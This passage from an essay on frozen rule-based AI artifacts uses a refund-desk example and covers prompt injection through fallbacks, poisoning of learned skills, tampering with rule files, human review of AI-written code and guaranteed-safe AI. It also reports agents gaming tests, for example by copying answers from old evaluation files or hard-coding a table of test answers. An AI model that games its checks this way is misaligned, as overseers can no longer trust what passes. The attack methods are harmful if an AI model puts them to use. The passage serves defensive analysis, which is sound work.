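But the customer could get the same refund by lying about the fault. Dongol uses a similar comparison to judge whether an agent leaks data. An agent is *relatively secure* if planted instructions reveal nothing that an attacker couldn't also learn from an agent that follows the same plan and ignores such instructions. This comparison suggests that the model at the refund desk adds little risk when it reads facts that a customer could lie about anyway. It would add a serious risk if it also read the delivery date from the message,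 because that date is in the order database, where a customer's lie can't change it.

The best defence against false data is therefore to use sources that the customer doesn't control, as Reddy and colleagues' checks did with airline bookings. The shop has no such record for a cracked kettle. It could ask for the kettle back before paying, but that delays honest customers' refunds and adds postage.

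### Flaws in the controller and changes to the file

A controller can have the same security flaws as any other software. If the refund desk's controller pastes an order number from a customer's message straight into a database query, it is open to SQL injection even though no language model is involved. Parameterised queries fix this, and Compiled AI's first check before deployment scans for code with this flaw. Automatic scans are good at finding familiar flaws like this one, but they may miss a fault in the logic, such as letting a customer claim the same refund twice.

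An attacker who can edit the artifact can change its decisions without supplying deceptive inputs. Changing the 30 in rule 2 to 300 would make the desk accept unopened items for most of a year, and every trace would look normal. An attacker could also edit a model agent's prompt, but changing a rule has a more certain effect.

COBRA guards against such changes with a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. When the user approves a description of a website or tool, COBRA stores its hash. If the file later changes, its hash no longer matches the stored one and the program stops. In five tests with altered descriptions, four attacks succeeded without this protection and none succeeded with it.

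The shop would have to store the hash separately from the file, because an attacker who could replace both would go unnoticed. It would also need to protect the controller's code. A matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since its approval, so the check would not catch a bad rule that was already in the file.

### Poisoned evidence

The editor reads records of past cases, so text that can't reach a model during deployment may still reach one between runs. The effect can also last longer, because a bad rule applies to every later case until someone removes it, whereas a planted instruction usually affects a step-by-step agent only during the current task. As *SkillJack* (2026) points out, the attacker doesn't need access to the stored knowledge and only has to get a poisoned record into the material the system learns from.

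An attacker may need to poison very few records. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) tested an attack on agents that turn their past experience into reusable skills. With one poisoned record among 30, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials. With two it succeeded in 21, and with three in all 25. A single strange record can look like an accident, but two or three that agree look like the kind of pattern the system is meant to learn. A wider test across six models, again with three poisoned records in 30, succeeded in 546 of 600 trials. The success rate was lowest against GPT-5.4, at 70 of 100 trials. The rates could be lower for a system like Kintsugi, whose editor can make only certain kinds of change.

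An attack can also use true records. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes one that uses real successes but omits the conditions that made the behaviour appropriate. Something similar could happen at the refund desk. Suppose the shop allows late returns of unopened gifts after Christmas, and the records of several approved returns mention the gifts but not the Christmas offer. The editor may then propose a rule that refunds any unopened gift at any time. In July, a customer could then return an old purchase by calling it a gift.

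An attacker can also make a system too strict. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), a security program catches a real attack but learns too broad a rule from it. The program still blocks the attack, but it also blocks legitimate actions.

An acceptance gate can reject a rule that makes its test cases worse, but some poisoned skills behave normally until a trigger appears, and a test bank without the trigger won't expose them. The shop can also limit how many records from any one customer reach the editor, though an attacker can open several accounts. If the shop records the evidence for each rule, as Kintsugi does, it can at least find and remove the affected rules once it knows that a record was planted.

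### Forcing a case into the fallback

If a controller decides 97% of requests and a language model handles the rest, an attacker can get more than 3% of their messages to the model by wording them strangely enough to trigger the fallback. This makes exposure to prompt injection greater than the 3% rate suggests. Calibrating the guard doesn't prevent this, since its guarantee covers only familiar messages. Against someone who knows how to trigger the fallback, the desk is only as secure as the fallback. If the system also learns from the fallback's answers, as Auto does, one successful injection could contribute to a permanent rule.

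The shop can reduce the damage by giving the fallback fewer privileges. David C relays the principle that a model that reads someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. At the refund desk, the model could explain the rules or suggest a decision, but it couldn't issue a payment.

Dongol proves that a strict version of this idea works for agents with a fixed plan. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, a separate program withdraws every tool that planted text could cause it to misuse, so the text can't cause any additional leak. The proof assumes, among other things, that each planted instruction triggers only one call. If the program withdraws the tools later, an attack can succeed before then. The agent also loses those tools for its own work, so it couldn't, for example, read an e-mail and then send a reply.

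Sending unusual cases to a clerk avoids prompt injection, but clerks can be deceived in other ways, and a flood of strange messages could keep them from helping honest customers.

### Predictable policies

A frozen policy also gives attackers something stable to study. A fraudster can find the refund desk's limits by sending a few test requests, and what they learn stays valid until the shop changes its rules. Foerster and colleagues' fake cookie notice worked partly because so many plans for using websites begin by looking for a cookie notice. The shop can check its records of requests for customers who make many similar claims, but a patient attacker can spread the requests over time and across accounts.

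A simple game called *matching pennies* shows why predictability can be costly. Two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The attacker wins if the choices match, and the defender wins if they differ. If the defender chooses heads with probability p, the attacker wins with probability p by choosing heads and 1 − p by choosing tails. The attacker's best chance of winning is therefore

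max(p, 1 − p)

A defender who always chooses heads (p = 1) loses every time to an attacker who knows this. The defender's best p is ½, which limits the attacker to winning half the time. That limit holds even if the attacker knows that p = ½, as long as the individual choices stay secret.

A shop faces a similar problem when it decides which returned parcels to open. If it opens only those worth more than $100, a fraudster can safely send back empty boxes for $90 items. Suppose it instead opens a random share q of all parcels. A fraudster gains $90 if nobody opens the box and, in this invented example, loses $360 in penalties if somebody does. The average gain per parcel is

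90(1 − q) − 360q = 90 − 450q

This is negative once q exceeds 0.2, so opening slightly more than one parcel in five makes the fraud unprofitable on average, even if the shop announces the rate. But a fraudster who uses throwaway accounts and loses nothing when caught will still profit unless the shop opens every parcel.

The controller can choose inspections at random and still be repeatable if it saves the random number it draws in the recorded state, as with the clock. An auditor can then replay the decision, but a customer can't predict it. The refund decision itself should not be random, because two customers with the same cracked kettle should get the same answer.

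A language model's natural variation is a poor substitute for deliberate randomness because nobody has chosen its probabilities to make fraud unprofitable, and people can exploit it by asking repeatedly. A customer who sends the same plea about opened headphones 100 times may eventually get it approved, whereas rule 2 produces a refusal on day 31 however often the customer asks.

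## Who checks the knowledge before it is deployed

The refund desk gives the same answer however often a customer asks, so a bad rule harms every customer it covers. The seventh premise is that everything added to the artifact should have been added. This depends on the checks a change must pass before it affects any decision.

If a language model runs the desk, a supervisor can read each proposed payment and stop the wrong ones, but has to keep up with 10,000 requests a month. With a controller, the supervisor might instead read 20 proposed rule changes a month and have time to test each one. But the supervisor has to judge each rule before seeing the cases it will decide, and one careless approval can affect thousands of them. Kintsugi doesn't require a person's approval, because a program accepts or rejects every edit.

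### What each check can show

The typing error that turned 30 days into 13 in rule 2 would get past some checks and not others:

| Check | What a pass shows | Would it catch the 13? |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | The rule has a valid form and refers to things that exist | No, because 13 is a valid number of days |
| Test bank | The artifact gives the expected answers in these cases | Only if the bank has a working item returned between day 14 and day 30 |
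| Human review | A person found no reason to object | If the reviewer knows the shop's terms and reads closely |
| Formal proof | The artifact has a stated property in every state of a model | Only if the stated property includes the 30 days |

Even a proof requires someone to write down the property to be proved. If the shop's lawyer had typed 13 into the terms of sale, all four checks could approve the rule.

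### What 134 passes are worth

Kintsugi's editor learned from the 134 games that Kintsugi won, so those wins don't reliably limit its failure rate on new games. If the editor hadn't learned from them, and they were independent and representative, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 2.2%. The limit would still be higher for rarer tasks, such as those involving a lamp. These make up only 18 of the games, so their exact 95% limit would be 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15%. The wins set no limit for kinds of task that aren't among the 134 games.

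A bank also loses value when a gate uses it to choose among many candidates. Suppose the refund desk's bank holds 40 requests, and the editor proposes a rule that mishandles 5% of real requests. The rule passes with probability

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

If the editor proposes ten such rules, each wrong about different requests, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

Nobody has cheated, yet the gate has probably accepted a bad rule.

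*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example of fitting a prompt to a small set of test cases. Its researchers adjusted the prompt of a "judge", a language model that grades other programs' work, until the judge matched human labels in 80% of 15 cases. With the same prompt, it matched in 51.9% of the full set of 54, which implies a rate of only about 41% on the 39 cases not used for tuning.

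Trying more candidates can still help. *SkillBoost* (2026), which improves written skills for agents, accepts an edit only if it helps without doing too much damage elsewhere. Its accuracy on ALFWorld rose from 74.9% with one candidate to 82.0% with four, but barely rose after that.

The usual remedy is to use separate cases for guiding the editor and for evaluating it. *Weight Coding* (2026), in which agents edit a recommender system, uses three sets of days. The agents search for edits on the first set, a program discards edits whose effect reverses on the second, and the third is never used to guide edits. In stress tests for *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), agents that overfitted always did so through direct access to the test data, for example by training on it. An editor like Kintsugi's must see failures to diagnose them, but these could come from a separate set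 of games. The reserved cases also become a less reliable test if developers keep changing the artifact in response to results on them, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping a private test set and adding new examples regularly.

### Passing the test without doing the job

An editor can also pass a test in a way its designers didn't intend. In early runs described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents found the expected answer in files from previous evaluations and copied it. These runs scored 100% on all six groups of tests, while runs without cheating scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The researchers noticed because the agents had also passed a test that was impossible to pass without cheating.

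A shop could plant such a case deliberately, for example a request whose "correct" answer contradicts its own terms. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses this idea to measure cheating by giving models programming tasks that they can complete only by exploiting the tests. The leading models of the time often did so, and stronger models generally did so more often.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far passing tests can mislead. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query.

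Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the system chose which drafts to develop. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers.

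Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, meeting a measure without achieving its purpose, but some of it is probably ordinary failure to make the parts of a large program work together. They also found smaller gaps in stronger models, which seems to contradict *ImpossibleBench*. Both could be right, since a stronger model needs a shortcut less often but may be better at finding one when the task is impossible.

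Small, readable artifacts are easier to check. A reviewer who opened the file would easily recognise a 2,900-line table of answers. A flaw in the scoring method is harder to spot. In *Weight Coding*, an edit that made the system's descriptions of different items nearly identical raised its score from 0.626 to 0.639, because the scoring program treated ties as successes. The researchers changed the program to count ties against the edit.

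A gate also misses any harm it doesn't measure. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents learn skills from a mixture of ordinary and malicious tasks. The agents became better at ordinary tasks in 15 of 21 set-ups and completed more of the malicious ones in 17. Both changes therefore occurred in at least 11 set-ups, which a gate that measured only usefulness would have rated as improvements.

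### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the refund desk requires customers to send a photo of every fault and return the faulty item. One edit drops the photo requirement for items under $50 because checking photos costs too much, and another drops the return requirement for the same items because postage costs too much. With only one of these edits, a customer who invents a fault still has to fake a photo or give up the item. With both, a customer can falsely claim that a $40 kettle is faulty, keep it and get the money back.

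A gate that tests each edit against the old artifact never tests the edits together. Kintsugi does better by testing each edit on top of the ones already accepted, but this helps only if the bank includes a case where a customer lies about a fault. The cases that people write for one edit may not reveal its effect on another. *SpecBench* is the closest large-scale evidence, where agents built features that worked separately but failed together, though a program feature is not the same as a rule.

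The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. A set of k changes contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 changes make 190 pairs, and XCON's roughly 3,100 changes a year would make about 4.8 million. A program can ignore pairs that never apply to the same request, but groups of three or more changes can also cause problems.

Testing several edits at once saves time but makes it harder to find the one at fault. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), the gate three times removed one rule from a failed batch and retested the rest. The remaining edits passed in one of those retests.

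Some accepted changes have no effect. In *Admitted Is Not Effective* (2026), Treude and Baltes let Claude Code propose changes to its own instructions after each session. In seven informative tests, two changes eliminated the unwanted action, one reduced it and four did neither. A model may not follow an instruction it is given. A controller always applies a rule that it reaches, but it never reaches one placed below a broader rule, and these unused rules make the file longer for the next reviewer.

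### People reviewing what AI has written

The best recent evidence on human review comes from software. Programmers submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues can examine before the changes enter the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double output per engineer within a year.

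The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, a person approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

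Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and slow damage to the code. The review figures are also trends at one company without a comparison group, and someone who approves a change without comment may have understood it fully.

Reviewers were apparently short of time, but they did not seem to trust AI-written changes more than others. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. After the target was set, the AI-written changes received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance.

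Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in public projects and found that 61% got no review. But in projects that also had human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of people's comments on AI-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes.

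*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, though they described checking both in similar ways.

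None of this measures whether reviewers understood what they approved. A shop could test that by adding wrong rules to the review queue and counting how many are approved. Rules should be easier to review than code because they are shorter, and a program can show which of last year's decisions a new rule would have changed. But if the editor can write 200 rules a month, the shop may face the same shortage of attention as the software company. It could limit proposals to the number its reviewers can read.

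### Asking powerful AI for proofs

Some researchers want to require prior approval for AI far more capable than one that handles refunds. The AI would produce something that people or simple programs can check, and that output would be used only after it passed. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that this is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities or better. Humans would write specifications, and the AI would have to prove that its designs or actions meet them. The argument relies on two facts about proofs. Checking a proof is mechanical even though finding one can be very hard, and no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

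A small example shows why the checker needn't trust whoever found the proof. Suppose a heating controller halves the difference x between a room's temperature and the target every minute. Someone proposes the function V(x) = x² as a *certificate*, a compact object that makes a proof easy to check. After one minute its value is

V(x/2) = x²/4

This is smaller than V(x) for every x except zero, so the room approaches the target from any starting temperature. The proof takes one line of algebra, and it is just as valid if an untrustworthy AI came up with V.

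Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the name *guaranteed safe AI* to a family of such approaches. They combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that checks the proof. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to supply the evidence before deployment. A specification might limit how much likelier the AI makes some harm than if it did nothing:

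P(harm | the AI acts) − P(harm | it does nothing) ≤ ε

where the world model supplies both probabilities and people choose ε.

Researchers can try to turn a trained neural network into a program that a verifier can handle. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an automatic method for doing this with small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. This method is a more ambitious version of the attempts to extract decision trees from game-playing networks.

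### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that specifying what to prove and modelling the world are harder than the proof itself. A shop can state precisely that it never refunds opened items that work, but "treat customers fairly" has no agreed formula. The world model can also be wrong. The proofs about aircraft avoidance depend on assumptions about how quickly pilots react, and nobody has a comparable model of how people or economies respond to a powerful AI. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof based on current physics would survive the next revision of physics, and another researcher who suspects that proving anything important about an extremely complex system is impossible.

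Much competence may also be hard to put into readable form. Kintsugi's rules reached 52% on WebShop, while small trained networks did far better. Success with small networks on simple tasks is weak evidence about models with billions of weights.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal partly avoids this second objection, because an AI nobody understands could still supply a proof for each action it recommends. A verified system can also contain an unverified part. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Nora Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a simple backup controller. If the proof covers all three together, the main controller can be a neural network. Monitors can also check whether events still fit the world model, though they may detect a mismatch too late.

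The optimists have some practical evidence. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But the work needed for proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann hopes that AI can now do most of it. Trust would then depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people would still have to review, though they would have much less text to read. This seems the most convincing case for the approach, and it works best for software, where a specification can be exact.

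Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed its Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million, originally to show that AI could do safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that success would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the agency would no longer fund specialised AI for this purpose, because general models had improved faster than expected.

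By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight cybersecurity projects and says a planned funding round for systems such as energy grids will not go ahead. The programme still develops tools for checking AI's work, but it has mostly stopped trying to show that powerful AI should have to undergo such checks.

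### Correcting a frozen artifact in a hurry

Careful approval takes time, and sometimes a shop can't wait. Replacing a rule file takes seconds, so most of the delay comes from noticing a fault and deciding what to do. The number of bad decisions made during that delay depends on how fast the controller acts. At 10,000 requests a month, a bad rule that affects 5% of requests makes about 33 wrong decisions in two days. Knight Capital's program made roughly 1,500 trades a second, so it would have made almost 180,000 more trades during two minutes of discussion.

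The quickest correction is usually a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version that worked. Cao and colleagues designed Kintsugi's record of accepted edits partly to make rollbacks possible. A rollback has to restore the rules, the controller and its settings. When Knight removed its new code but left the reused setting in place, the fault spread to seven more servers.

A rollback doesn't reverse decisions already made, but traces make them easy to find. For the 13-day error, the shop can list every refusal under rule 2 between day 14 and day 30, rerun those requests with the corrected rule and write to the customers.

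Deleting a single rule is risky because the controller then checks its cases against the next rule. If an employee deletes rule 2, the controller moves on to rule 3, which refunds any unopened item, even one delivered years ago. The safer change is to keep rule 2's conditions and change its action to "send to clerk".

Some emergencies, such as the recall of a kettle with a dangerous switch, need a new rule because no earlier version of the file covers them. The shop could let any employee on duty add a rule that sends a group of cases to clerks, but require a second person and the full test bank for a rule that pays or refuses by itself. An attacker who gained an employee's access could flood the clerks with cases but couldn't pay out money. If the usual checks take too long, an emergency rule could take effect before them and expire after three days unless it passes.

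This arrangement needs someone who can take over. No clerk can take over from ACAS X when another aircraft is approaching, and switching it off would leave the pilots without its advice. Its developers therefore have to find nearly all of its faults before it flies.
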